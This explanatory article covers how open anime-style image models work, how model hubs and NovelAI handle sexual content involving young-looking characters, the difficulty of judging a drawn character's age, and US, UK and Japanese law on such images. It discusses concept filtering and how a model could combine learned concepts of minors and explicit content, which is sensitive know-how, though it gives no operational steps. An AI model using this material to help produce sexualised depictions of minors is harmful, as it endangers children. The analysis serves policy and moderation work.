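# Open anime-style image models and model-hub rules on sexual content with young-looking characters

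## Open image models, model hubs and the age of a drawn character

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters, the numbers that determine what the program draws, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it at home. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, released in 2022. Hobbyists soon trained versions of it that draw in the style of Japanese animation, and most of these spread through model hubs, websites where people publish and download models. Civitai specialises in image models, while Hugging Face hosts models of all kinds.

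Hubs have different rules on sexual content, but most restrict it when it involves minor-coded characters, meaning fictional characters presented as under 18 by their appearance, stated age or context. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) compared the policies of seven hubs and found that five prohibit or restrict models for showing minors in sexual contexts. How far hubs can apply such a rule depends on how the models work and on whether anyone can tell how old a drawn character is meant to be.

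### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Nearly all open image models are diffusion models or close relatives. They are trained on a large collection of captioned pictures. The training program adds a measured amount of random noise to a picture and has a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error in the estimate. In symbols, training minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε̂(x, t, c)‖², where ε is the noise, ε̂ is the network's estimate of it, x is the noisy picture, t is the amount of noise and c is the caption.

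Generating an image reverses this process. The user types a description, called the prompt, and the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) write this as x = M(p, z), where the model M takes a prompt p and starting noise z and produces an image x. The same prompt with different noise gives a different picture.

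A model of the Stable Diffusion type has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a denoising network removes noise, and an autoencoder converts between ordinary pictures and a compressed form. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the research behind Stable Diffusion, moved the denoising into the compressed form, which reduced the computing needed enough for home users to run such models. A picture now takes seconds on a graphics card and minutes on an ordinary processor. Some newer models, including FLUX.1, use a related method called flow matching, which also turns noise into a picture in stages.

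The finished model file is hard to moderate because it contains no pictures for a reviewer to look through. The practical way to learn what a model can draw is to read its description or run it.

### Base models, fine-tunes, merges and LoRAs

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most people start with one that someone else has made. A base model is a general model that others are built from. A fine-tune is a base model trained further on a chosen set of pictures. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that changes what a model draws, for instance by adding a character or an artist's style. According to Creţu and colleagues, making one typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics card. A merge blends the parameters of two or more models without using new pictures.

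These relations form family trees. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped them across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. A merge has more than one parent and may inherit abilities from each. A model listed as a "base" may also derive from another model. Illustrious, Pony and NoobAI, three families of anime and cartoon models, all derive from a later Stable Diffusion model called SDXL, but Wang and colleagues note that hubs list them as base models because so many people build on them.

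Complete models are a small minority of what a hub hosts. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted about 232,000 files on Civitai up to January 2025. Around 4% were complete models and 94% were add-ons that do nothing without one. The share of add-ons has grown with each generation of base model. In the part of Hugging Face that *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) covers, they made up about half the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the overwhelming majority for the newer Flux. A reviewer who looks at a LoRA add-on therefore sees only part of what determines its images, which also depend on the complete model that the user pairs it with, often after downloading it.

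### Booru tags and ratings

Much of the skill of anime models comes from training on boorus, image boards whose users label each picture with many short tags. The largest source is Danbooru, which NovelAI used to train an influential early anime model. *Danbooru2021*, a snapshot of the site for machine-learning researchers, held 4.9 million pictures and 162 million tags, or about 33 tags per picture. Captions from the open web are vaguer, and many do not describe the picture at all.

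Some tags name the artist, franchise or characters, while a large general group describes hair, clothes, poses and objects. The tagged pictures are close to ideal for teaching a model a named character, because fans apply the same name to hundreds or thousands of pictures by different artists, in different clothes and places, and the features that stay constant are the character's own. Training can strengthen this effect. In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) gave character names their own position in the training text and made them less likely to be dropped when the program randomly omitted tags, a standard measure against rote learning. The model then learned characters faster and mixed up their features less, though it sometimes drew a specific character nobody had requested.

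Tags also have weaknesses. Park and colleagues found that the tag "doctor" could mean a profession or one particular character, and their early model confused the two. Many crowded pictures had only a few tags, and there were too few examples of unusual actions for the model to learn from.

Each picture also has a content rating, which in the 2021 snapshot was safe, questionable or explicit. Uploaders chose the rating and seem to have picked questionable when in doubt. Roughly three-quarters of the pictures were rated safe and a tenth explicit. The rating records how sexual a picture is, not the age of anyone in it. Removing every explicit picture therefore doesn't filter by age, and a developer who keeps them all needs some other signal to find the characters who look young.

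Booru vocabulary has spread well beyond the big anime models. People who make LoRAs seldom write captions by hand. They use automatic taggers, several popular ones of which were trained on Danbooru data. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded files on Civitai and could identify the captioning method for about 11,000. More than 70% of those matched Danbooru's vocabulary. Even among models of real people, 42.6% included Danbooru tags.

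### Composition

Image models can combine things they learned from separate pictures. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) shows Stable Diffusion drawing lizards and goldfish in colours that no real animal has. But when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, the model tinted the background or the light and left the animal black and white.

To find out when models can combine properties in new ways, Okawa and colleagues trained small models on simple shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. Four of the eight possible combinations, if well chosen, are enough to show a model what changing each property looks like, and the trained models went on to draw combinations they had never seen. This ability appeared abruptly during training. Okawa and colleagues explain that a picture is right only if every property is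 right, so the success rates for each property multiply. A model that gets each of three properties right half the time draws one picture in eight correctly, while one that gets each right 90% of the time draws nearly three in four correctly.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how much variety diffusion models need in training to draw unseen combinations of features. When each shape had appeared in about two colours, their models drew unseen pairs of shape and colour correctly about 40% of the time. With six or more colours per shape, they were right every time. Adding more pictures of pairs already seen brought no consistent gain. Some pairings stayed difficult, especially shape with number of objects. The models also did badly on values outside their training range. Those trained on circles with radii of up to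 20 pixels were failing by 27. These results suggest that diffusion models recombine familiar features much more easily than they produce new ones, though these were tiny models drawing geometry, and a large model trained on millions of illustrations may behave differently.

This matters for concept filtering, which means removing every image of a given kind from the training data so that the model does not learn it. Creţu and colleagues argue that removing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) alone is not enough. Laws and policies differ on how far that term extends beyond images of real children. They split the definition in United States law into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned both from separate, lawful pictures may be able to combine them, so the developer has to remove at least one of the two entirely. They tested removing images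 of children, and their definition of "child" includes paintings and digital art as well as photographs, because a model can apply a body shape learned from artwork to a realistic image.

An anime model trained on a whole booru learns to depict young characters from innocent scenes and sexual content from explicit pictures of adults. Deleting pictures that combine the two from the training data is worth doing, but it does not remove the model's ability to combine them.

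### Where someone can set a rule

A rule can apply at five points between the first training picture and the finished image, and whoever is in charge sees something different at each.

| Point of control | Who sets the rule | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Every picture and caption |
| Licence | The holder of rights in the model | What users disclose or others report |
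| Hub listing | The hub | The file, its description and its sample pictures |
| On-site generation | The hub | Each request and each result |
| Private computer | The legislature | Nothing, short of a police search |

Filtering a base model's training data has the most far-reaching effect on later models, because every descendant starts from what the base model learned. But Wagner and Cetinic point out that people who make fine-tunes use their own small, mostly undisclosed collections, so cleaning the base model's data does little about what they add later. Laufer and colleagues found that licences also tend to shift from restrictive towards permissive terms as models descend from one another, sometimes in conflict with the parent model's terms.

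The hub is the one intermediary through which most of these files pass, and its position is awkward. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes a model as both content and tool. It may reproduce material from its training data, which resembles an ordinary moderation problem, but it can also do things its uploader never mentioned. The paper's main example is a language model trained on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded to Hugging Face in 2022. Hugging Face had no suitable content policy. Its chief executive first suggested leaving the file available with more warnings and switching off the on-site demonstration. Staff later blocked access altogether, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

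The two remedies in that case fall under separate rows of the table. Switching off the demonstration falls under on-site generation, where the hub makes the images or text on its own servers and can check the request before it runs and the result before anyone receives it. Blocking the file falls under listing. Civitai offers both listing and on-site generation. *Civiverse* (2024) notes that researchers can collect only the pictures that users choose to post, and that the number generated is probably far higher.

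A hub cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded, because the program runs on a private computer and needs no connection to the site. Wagner and Cetinic note this problem with sexual images of real people. Civitai forbade users to share such images publicly while it still hosted models of those people, but it had no control over what anyone did with a downloaded model. The same is true for images of drawn characters.

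### How old is a drawing?

To apply any of these rules, a person or program must decide which characters count as minors. A real person in a photograph has an actual age, even if a moderator cannot find it out, but a drawn character has only the age that somebody assigned to it, and often nobody has assigned one.

A hypothetical comic introduces a railway engineer as 34 years old. In the main story, the artist draws her seven heads tall, a normal proportion for an anime adult. The comic also has short humorous strips in the chibi style, where a character's head takes up between a third and a half of her height and the eyes fill much of the face. In one strip, she waits on a platform in a yellow raincoat and rubber boots. Her stated age and the source material make her an adult, but her proportions and raincoat suggest a small child, and the setting doesn't indicate her age. Someone who knows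 the comic sees a joke about a grown woman in the rain, while someone who sees only this picture sees a child.

People who label fictional characters for other purposes have had to rank such clues. Under the guidelines in *S-VoCAL* (2026), a dataset for inferring how characters in books should sound, annotators use a character's stated age if it is realistic. Otherwise they go by behaviour and social role, so a character who attends elementary school counts as a child. A "200-year-old vampire" goes into whichever category its behaviour and appearance suggest. Annotators leave the field blank if they can't reach a reasonable conclusion, but a moderator still has to decide whether to remove the picture.

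Appearance is an especially poor guide to age in anime, because the style uses the features by which people recognise youth. *Designing Animated Characters for Children of Different Ages*, from Disney's research group, reviews evidence that adults with larger eyes look younger to viewers, and notes that animated characters generally exaggerate youthful features. In *From Pixels to Personas*, Liu, Pei and Zhu (2026) analysed some 126,000 character portraits and found that softer or sexualised female traits have become more prominent since the 2000s, part of a shift towards *moe*, a style meant to evoke affection for the character. Characters with moe-style faces also tended to be more popular. The study did not measure how old the characters look, but if large eyes and a soft face are common across the medium, they do little to distinguish a character of 16 from one of 26.

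Viewers may also disagree with the artist about a character's age. No study in this literature establishes how often they do, but *What Race Do They Represent* (Lu, 2009) reports a similar disagreement about race. Lu showed 1,046 raters, most of them white, portraits of 341 anime characters. The designers had intended more than half of the characters to be Asian, but the raters took many of them for white.

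Software also has difficulty judging age. Even for photographs, *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) describes apparent age as subjective and often biased, with a tendency to judge young people older than they are. This is a problem for child protection because minors can be mistaken for adults. Drawings add another difficulty, since an age estimator that works from faces must first find the face, and *Danbooru2021* reports that standard face detectors fail on drawings.

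Whoever writes the rule has to choose which sign of a character's age prevails when the signs conflict. If stated age decides, one line of text can make any character count as an adult. If appearance decides, the rule also covers many adult characters drawn in anime style. A rule that applies whenever there is any single sign of youth protects the most, but it also removes the most pictures of adult characters. Laws differ on this choice, and Civitai has drawn the line in different places for photorealistic images and stylized ones, which look drawn.

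The clues to a character's age also depend on where the hub checks. A LoRA's page usually names the character and the franchise, so a reviewer can look up an official age. In on-site generation, the hub can read any age the user typed. A picture made at home and uploaded later may come with neither a character name nor a stated age, so the moderator has only the proportions, clothes and background to go on.

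## How the law treats drawn and photorealistic depictions

Laws against sexual images of children developed around photographs, which were evidence that someone had abused a real child. A computer-generated picture may involve no child, and countries disagree on whether and why to ban it. For such pictures, American law depends mainly on whether the picture is obscene, and British law on the impression it gives. Japanese law depends on whether it involves a real child.

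### United States: real children or obscenity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most sexual speech, but not child pornography (the older statutory name for CSAM) or obscenity. The Supreme Court ruled in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that child pornography is unprotected because making it harms the children in it. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated this test in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), a ruling on AI images.

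In 1996 Congress expanded the definition of child pornography to include images made without children. The law covered any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexual conduct, and any material promoted in a way that conveyed that impression. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court found both provisions overbroad, as Pathway's *Ruling gives AI-generated child porn a constitutional loophole* (2026) recounts. The government had argued that virtual images encourage abusers, that abusers could use them to persuade children, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a real child was involved. The Court replied that such images record no crime and their production creates no victims, and that the government cannot ban lawful speech because it resembles unlawful speech.

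Congress amended the definition of child pornography again in 2003. Under 18 U.S.C. 2256(8), it now covers images made using a real minor, images altered so that an identifiable minor seems to take part in sexual conduct, and digital images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The statute excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings from that test, so an anime-style picture cannot meet it, however young the character looks. A photorealistic picture can meet it, but section 2252A gives the defendant a defence if no actual minor was involved in making the picture, unless it shows an identifiable minor.

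A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers drawings. It applies to visual depictions "of any kind", expressly including drawings and cartoons, that are obscene and depict a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. Producing, distributing or receiving such an image carries five to twenty years in prison, the same range as for child pornography. A second branch of the statute covers certain images that appear to show a minor and lack serious value, even if they do not meet the rest of the *Miller* test. A federal court in Iowa held that branch unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008), a case about manga, but the Eleventh Circuit rejected a challenge to it in 2011.

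Prosecutors use section 1466A against anime images. A jury convicted Eddie Seaton of receiving obscene images under that section and of possessing child pornography under another statute. Seaton argued that applying section 1466A to anime was unconstitutional because the images depict no real children. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in 2025, because the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case, which they described as a conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

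Obscenity law is hard for a hub to apply because nobody knows for certain whether a picture is obscene until a jury decides. Community standards vary from place to place, and serious value has to be judged from the whole work. A moderator looking at one picture from a long comic has little chance of predicting the verdict.

### Keeping images at home: *United States v. Anderegg*

Americans have had a right to keep obscene material at home since *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court declined to extend that right to CSAM showing actual children. Neither decision clearly settles whether the right covers realistic AI-generated sexual images of children.

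According to the government, Wisconsin software engineer Steven Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion on a personal laptop, added components that extended what it could draw, and generated hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of young children. The case began when Meta reported an Instagram account that had sent such images to a minor. Police traced the account and searched Anderegg's home and devices. The government concedes that none of the charged images shows an actual child. By contrast, federal prosecutions over AI images have usually involved altered pictures of real children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*.

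In 2025 the district court dismissed the possession charge but kept the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The government appealed, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal on August 25, 2026. It held that *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* controlled the case, and that the government's arguments were substantially the ones the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The judges had "some concerns" about where those precedents draw the line, given how realistic the images have become, but said only the Supreme Court could change that.

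Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher cited in El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*, notes that the protection covers only keeping the material at home, not how it got there. Producing it, downloading it from someone else or taking it out of the house can still lead to prosecution. A person who generates an obscene image on a home computer may therefore commit a crime by making it but not by keeping it. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Anderegg's images were photorealistic, but the reasoning applies at least as well to drawings, which are further from any record of real abuse.

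The law may change. Judges Lee and Kolar wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision, El Espectador reports. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also calls on the Court to clarify the law. A question that did not arise in 2002 is whether a model's training data included real CSAM. If it did, it is less clear that the model's images have no victim. The Seventh Circuit said the record in *Anderegg* did not allow it to assess whether the training data included such material.

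### State law, models and hubs in the United States

Texas law is more explicit than federal law about what it covers. Senate Bill 20, in force since September 2025, makes it a felony to possess, view or promote obscene material containing a depiction that appears to be of a child under 18. It applies whether the depiction is an image of an actual child, a cartoon or animation, or an image made with AI software. Because the test is how old the person depicted appears to be, the Texas law addresses the question of age more directly than section 1466A does. But the material must also be obscene, and a defendant who kept a drawing at home could raise the same *Stanley* argument that succeeded in *Anderegg*. Texas is outside the Seventh Circuit, so its courts need not follow that ruling.

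All these statutes concern images. Section 1466A defines a visual depiction to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and a prosecutor might argue that this covers a model. The phrase fits an ordinary picture file far better, because a picture file always opens as the same picture, whereas a model's output varies. Prosecutors could also charge a model's supplier with aiding another person's crime, but they would have to prove that the supplier meant to help.

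A second Texas law, House Bill 149, does apply to AI systems. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone from developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child pornography. This standard is hard to meet because almost any image model has some other use. The bill also refers to the state's child pornography offence, not the new one that names cartoons.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most liability for what their users post, but it does not block federal criminal prosecutions. A hub that knowingly distributes obscene images can therefore be charged under section 1466A. The pictures on a model's page are a more obvious risk to the hub than the model file. Federal law also requires online services to report apparent child pornography once they know of it, but the offences that trigger this duty do not include section 1466A. An American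 hub must therefore report a photorealistic sexual image of a child that it finds on its servers, but not an obscene drawing, though leaving the drawing up could be a crime.

### United Kingdom: the impression a picture gives

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making and sharing indecent photographs of people under 18. In 1994, Parliament extended the ban to pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet confirms that this includes AI images. Prosecutors do not have to show that a real child was involved, and they need to prove only that the picture is indecent, which is a lower bar than obscenity.

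Under the 1978 Act, a picture is treated as showing a child if the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. This rules out the argument that a generated figure with a child's face and an adult's body has no definite age.

Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings and other images that do not look like photographs. It makes possessing a "prohibited image of a child" an offence with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The image must be pornographic, must either focus on certain parts of a child's body or show one of a list of sexual acts, and must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The child can be imaginary, and the same predominant impression test applies as for pseudo-photographs. In 2014 Robul Hoque, a man from Middlesbrough, received a suspended sentence for possessing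 manga-style images of this kind.

Whether an image is drawn or photorealistic matters less in England than in the United States, because either kind can be illegal. The distinction still affects the penalty, since making an indecent pseudo-photograph carries up to ten years in prison. It matters a great deal in Scotland, because section 62 does not extend there.

Until 2026 these laws also concerned only images. They too cover stored data that can be converted into a picture, but the government evidently did not think this included models, because the factsheet describes models optimised to create CSAM as "not currently illegal". The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes them illegal. Under the new section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, it is an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing includes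 a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover both model files and on-site generation. The maximum sentence is five years.

The Act covers drawn output in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, where it applies to prohibited images as well as photographs and pseudo-photographs. In Scotland, it applies only to photographs and pseudo-photographs. The factsheet mentions prohibited images without noting this exception, but courts will apply the Act. A LoRA made only to draw anime-style images of this kind would be illegal to supply in England but would fall outside this offence in Scotland.

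In late August 2026 the offence was not yet in force, and the official text marked all three versions as prospective, with no start date. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* had given June 29 as the expected date for possession of such models to become an offence, but under section 255 of the Act, provisions start by default on a day that ministers choose by regulation. The pornography offences that took effect on November 6 are separate provisions of the same Act.

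Those November offences have little effect on anime. They ban pornography in which someone is under 16 or pretends to be, even if the actors are adults. *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm PCB Byrne, explains that the offences cover AI images only if a reasonable person would think they showed real people. Under a limit quoted in Legal 500's *New Pornography Laws* (2026), a person does not count as pretending to be under 16 if the idea that they really are is "fanciful". The offences apply only in England and Wales, according to the Ministry of Justice's guidance.

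### What makes a model an illegal image generator?

The main difficulty in the British offence is the phrase "made or adapted for use for". A general anime model may be able to draw illegal images, but its developer made it to draw anime. The phrase most naturally means that this ability is not enough, and that prosecutors must show what the model was made or adapted to do. The factsheet supports this reading, saying that the offence targets people who optimise models to create CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. But a factsheet does not bind a court, and the Act also covers things made to "facilitate" the creation of such images, which could include an add-on that does only part of the work.

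A file's purpose is easiest to prove from its training pictures, description and sample images, and from what its maker told buyers. A hub sees only some of this material. If an uploader describes a file as a general style model, a moderator may have no sign of its purpose, although the same file with its training set would be plain evidence to the police.

Under the Act, people who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Hosts have a separate exemption for files that users upload, provided the host did not know at the time that the file was an illegal generator and removed it promptly on finding out. The Act therefore places no general duty on a hub to inspect every upload, although the Online Safety Act 2023 adds other duties. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that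 person is guilty too.

Testing a model is also a problem because it may produce an illegal image. The 2026 Act lets ministers authorise organisations to possess such generators for purposes such as testing. A volunteer moderator without authorisation would take a serious risk by testing a suspicious file.

### Japan: whether the child is real

Japan's 1999 law on child pornography originally banned making and distributing the material but not simply possessing it. A 2014 amendment made it an offence to possess child pornography to satisfy one's sexual interest, punishable by up to one year in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. The penalty took effect in July 2015, which gave people a year to dispose of what they had.

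The amendment did not cover manga, anime or other drawings of invented characters. An earlier bill would have required the government to study whether such material was connected to crimes against children, with a view to restricting it. Publishers and artists objected, and legislators dropped the clause. Opponents of including drawings mainly argued that the law exists to protect the rights of actual children, and that invented characters have no rights. Supporters of a ban replied that the drawings encourage people to see children sexually, much as the American government had argued in *Free Speech Coalition*.

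A "child" under the Act is a person under 18, and the courts take this to mean a person who exists, which matters more than the medium. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from photographs of real girls taken decades earlier. The pictures were child pornography because they depicted real children, even though the girls had grown up long before he made them. On the same reasoning, a realistic AI picture based on photographs of a particular child could fall under the Act. The Court did not address the much harder question of whether pictures from a model trained on thousands of different children depict any one of them.

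Sexual drawings can still break Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code, which bans distributing obscene material to the public, whatever the age of the people depicted. Keeping obscene material for private use is not a crime. In 2007 the Supreme Court upheld a publisher's fine over the manga *Misshitsu*. Police have also applied the article to AI-generated images. In April 2025 they arrested four people on suspicion of selling obscene AI-generated posters of women who did not exist.

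Article 175 also covers electronic records, so it might in theory apply to an image model. In the closest precedent, the Supreme Court in 2020 upheld the conviction of the artist Megumi Igarashi for distributing 3D scan data of her genitals, which recipients could use to make a physical copy. The data was not itself a picture, but it described one fixed object. An image model can produce ordinary images as readily as obscene ones, so a court would have to extend the precedent a long way to treat the model as obscene.

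### One model file in three countries

The 34-year-old railway engineer from the previous section looks like an adult in the main story of her comic and like a small child in its humorous strips. A fan in Japan could train a LoRA on both kinds of drawing and upload it to a hub run by an American company, where people in Wisconsin, England and Japan could download it. Some might use it with an anime model and others with a photorealistic one, making pictures whose content would be illegal in their country if its law counted the character as a child.

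| Law | How it decides who is a minor | Drawn as in the main story | Drawn as in the humorous strips | Photorealistic, with a child's appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Ordinary viewer's conclusion for realistic images; a jury's view of what is depicted for drawings | Adult | Open to argument | Minor |
| England | Predominant impression of the picture | Adult | Probably a child | Child |
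| Japan | Whether a real person under 18 is depicted | No child | No child | No child, unless based on a real one |

Her official age helps the American user most. Section 1466A does not specify how to weigh evidence of a drawn character's age, so a defence lawyer could show the jury the comic and argue that the picture depicts a woman of 34 in a familiar comic style. In England the same evidence would carry little weight, because the legal test is the impression the picture conveys, and an age stated in the comic does not change how she looks. A Japanese court would have no reason to consider her age.

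If the comic-strip-style picture shows a minor and is obscene, the Wisconsin user can be prosecuted for making it, but *Anderegg* protects keeping it at home. The English user can be prosecuted just for having it. The Japanese user commits no offence by making or keeping it, but could break Article 175 by posting it publicly. If the picture is photorealistic, the English user faces the heavier penalties of the 1978 Act, while Japanese law treats it the same way as the drawing unless it depicts a real child.

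None of this makes the LoRA itself illegal. The fan made it to draw a character from a comic, and its ability to draw her in a sexual scene comes largely from the model that a user pairs it with. But if someone retrains it specifically to make sexual pictures of her as a child, and says so on the model's page, having that file in England will be a crime once the British offence is in force, even if the person who has it never generates anything with it. The United States has no equivalent federal offence, and Japanese law would apply only if a court interpreted Article 175 broadly.

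The American company is harder to prosecute under British law. The new offence applies abroad to British nationals and to bodies formed under British law, so a British hub could not avoid it by moving its servers overseas, and a British employee of the American company could be personally liable. The company itself falls outside that rule, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it supplied the file in England when an English user downloaded it. In 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men in England who had published racist material through a server in California, because a substantial part of what they did took place in England. The argument for jurisdiction is weaker against an American company whose staff and computers are all in the United States.

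If the hub operated from Japan, its main criminal risk would come from the pictures on its pages. The Supreme Court of Japan held in 2014 that automatically sending obscene files from an American server to customers in Japan counted as distributing them. In 2021 it upheld the convictions of two men involved in running the video site FC2 as joint offenders with the users who uploaded obscene videos. A Japanese hub that hosted the retrained LoRA without sample pictures would probably break no Japanese law. Once the new offence starts, however, anyone who downloaded the LoRA in England would possess an illegal image generator.

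## NovelAI's anime model, from paid service to open weights

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories with AI. The American company Anlatan launched it in June 2021, a few weeks after a rival, AI Dungeon, angered its users by filtering sexual text about minors and letting staff read private stories that the filter flagged. For its fifth anniversary, NovelAI (2026) described its founding idea as writing "without limits and with privacy in mind".

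On October 3, 2022, six weeks after the public release of Stable Diffusion, NovelAI added an anime image generator. It had trained Stable Diffusion further on pictures from Danbooru, whose operators soon said they had no connection with NovelAI and did not condone its actions. Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022) describes a surge of traffic, largely from Japan and South Korea, and a hacking incident, which together forced NovelAI to pause the service for emergency maintenance. The intruder broke into the company's code repositories on October 6, and copies of its software and image model were soon circulating online, outside its control.

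Most of the anger that month concerned copyright and artists' livelihoods. On October 4, the Taiwanese gaming site 4Gamers reported that the most discussed pictures were the many "loli" drawings, and that the subjects people were generating included swimsuits and young boys. In Chinese fan usage, "loli" means a young-looking girl character, whether or not the picture is sexual. The article also appeared only a day after the launch and summarised Twitter posts without counting them, so it is weak evidence that the model readily drew sexualized young characters.

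The evidence that people used the generator for sexual pictures in general is stronger. Automaton's *Japanese porn site sees large influx of AI-generated art* (2022) attributes a rapid increase in AI-made works on FANZA, a Japanese adult-content store, to NovelAI's launch. FANZA responded by requiring a label on such works. The article does not discuss the characters' ages, but a model trained on Danbooru learns both young-looking characters and explicit scenes, so it could very likely combine them.

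### What NovelAI changed in Stable Diffusion

*NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*, an October 2022 blog post, explains NovelAI's main technical changes. One was to use the output of the text encoder's second-to-last layer instead of its last. When NovelAI's researchers prompted test versions for the turquoise-haired character Hatsune Miku in a red dress, the red tended to leak into her hair and eyes. With the earlier layer's output, the model learned more quickly to keep such details apart.

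NovelAI also changed how training pictures were cropped. Stable Diffusion's developers had cropped them to squares, so a picture labelled "crown" might no longer show one, and the model often drew people without heads or feet. NovelAI sorted its pictures into groups of similar shape and trained on one group at a time, which usually meant trimming fewer than 32 pixels. It also tripled the maximum prompt length, because lists of Danbooru tags quickly exceeded the original limit.

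NovelAI had also developed "hypernetworks", small networks that attach to a model and steer its output without altering the model. They worked especially well when only a few example pictures were available, as do the LoRA add-ons now common on hubs. The company does not let subscribers train image add-ons on its own service and has no plans to.

All these changes made the model better at drawing what the user asked for. The blog post does not discuss limits on what the model should draw. The nearest thing to a limit was a choice between two versions, "curated" and "full". According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, the curated version was trained on a somewhat smaller set of "cleaner and more focused images", while the full version was trained on a broader set and might produce "cruder concepts" more easily. The company recommends the curated version to people who want to avoid producing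 sensitive images by accident, for instance while streaming.

If "cleaner" means that the training set contained few explicit pictures, the curated version is a mild form of concept filtering. It would weaken the model's ability to produce sexual content but not young characters. Under Creţu and colleagues' argument, removing one of the two concepts can be enough if the removal is complete, but NovelAI does not describe it as complete. More importantly, the curated version is only a convenience for subscribers, since anyone who pays can select the full version. The second and third anime models came in one version each, but the company brought the choice back with V4 and still offers it with V5, its 2026 model.

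### The licence that came with Stable Diffusion

NovelAI built its anime model on Stable Diffusion, whose licence restricted how it could be used. Stable Diffusion's first versions came under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, where RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence". It allows people to use, modify and sell the model but forbids certain uses. Two of these restrictions bear on sexual images of young characters. Users may not break any applicable law with the model or use it for "exploiting, harming or attempting to exploit or harm minors in any way".

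The licence doesn't define a minor or mention fictional characters. Altering a photograph of a real child to make a sexual image plainly violates the second rule. With an invented character there is no child to exploit, so someone enforcing the rule would have to argue that the picture harms children indirectly, for example because an abuser uses it to persuade a child. The first rule covers drawings only where the law does. A user in England who makes a pornographic picture of the 34-year-old railway engineer, in the style her comic sometimes uses to give her a small child's proportions, may well be committing an offence and so breaching the licence. A user in Japan who makes the same picture and keeps it at home probably breaches neither rule.

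Anyone who passes on the original Stable Diffusion or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Companies that offer it as a hosted service must include the restrictions in their customer agreements. NovelAI's first two anime models derive from the original Stable Diffusion, and its third derives from SDXL, whose licence has the same requirement. The licences therefore required NovelAI to ban the exploitation of minors in its customer agreements for those three models. NovelAI trained V4 and later models from scratch, so any such rule for them is the company's own choice.

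The holders of rights in Stable Diffusion granted the licence, as did NovelAI for its own modifications, and they are best placed to enforce it. They would have to learn of a forbidden use, identify the person responsible and go to court. The court might also have to decide whether copyright protects a model's parameters. If it does not, the claim would depend on showing that the user had agreed to a contract. Child protection groups are not parties to the licence, and police do not enforce it, though they can prosecute the underlying crime whatever the licence permits.

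### Enforcing a rule without records

A hosted service should be the easiest place to enforce such a ban, because every request passes through the provider's computers. But in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, NovelAI promises not to log or store requests, uploaded pictures, edits or finished images. The promise predates the image generator. *You are not being tracked* (ChemicalSkylines, 2022) quotes terms under which the company would not log the content of requests "without your explicit consent".

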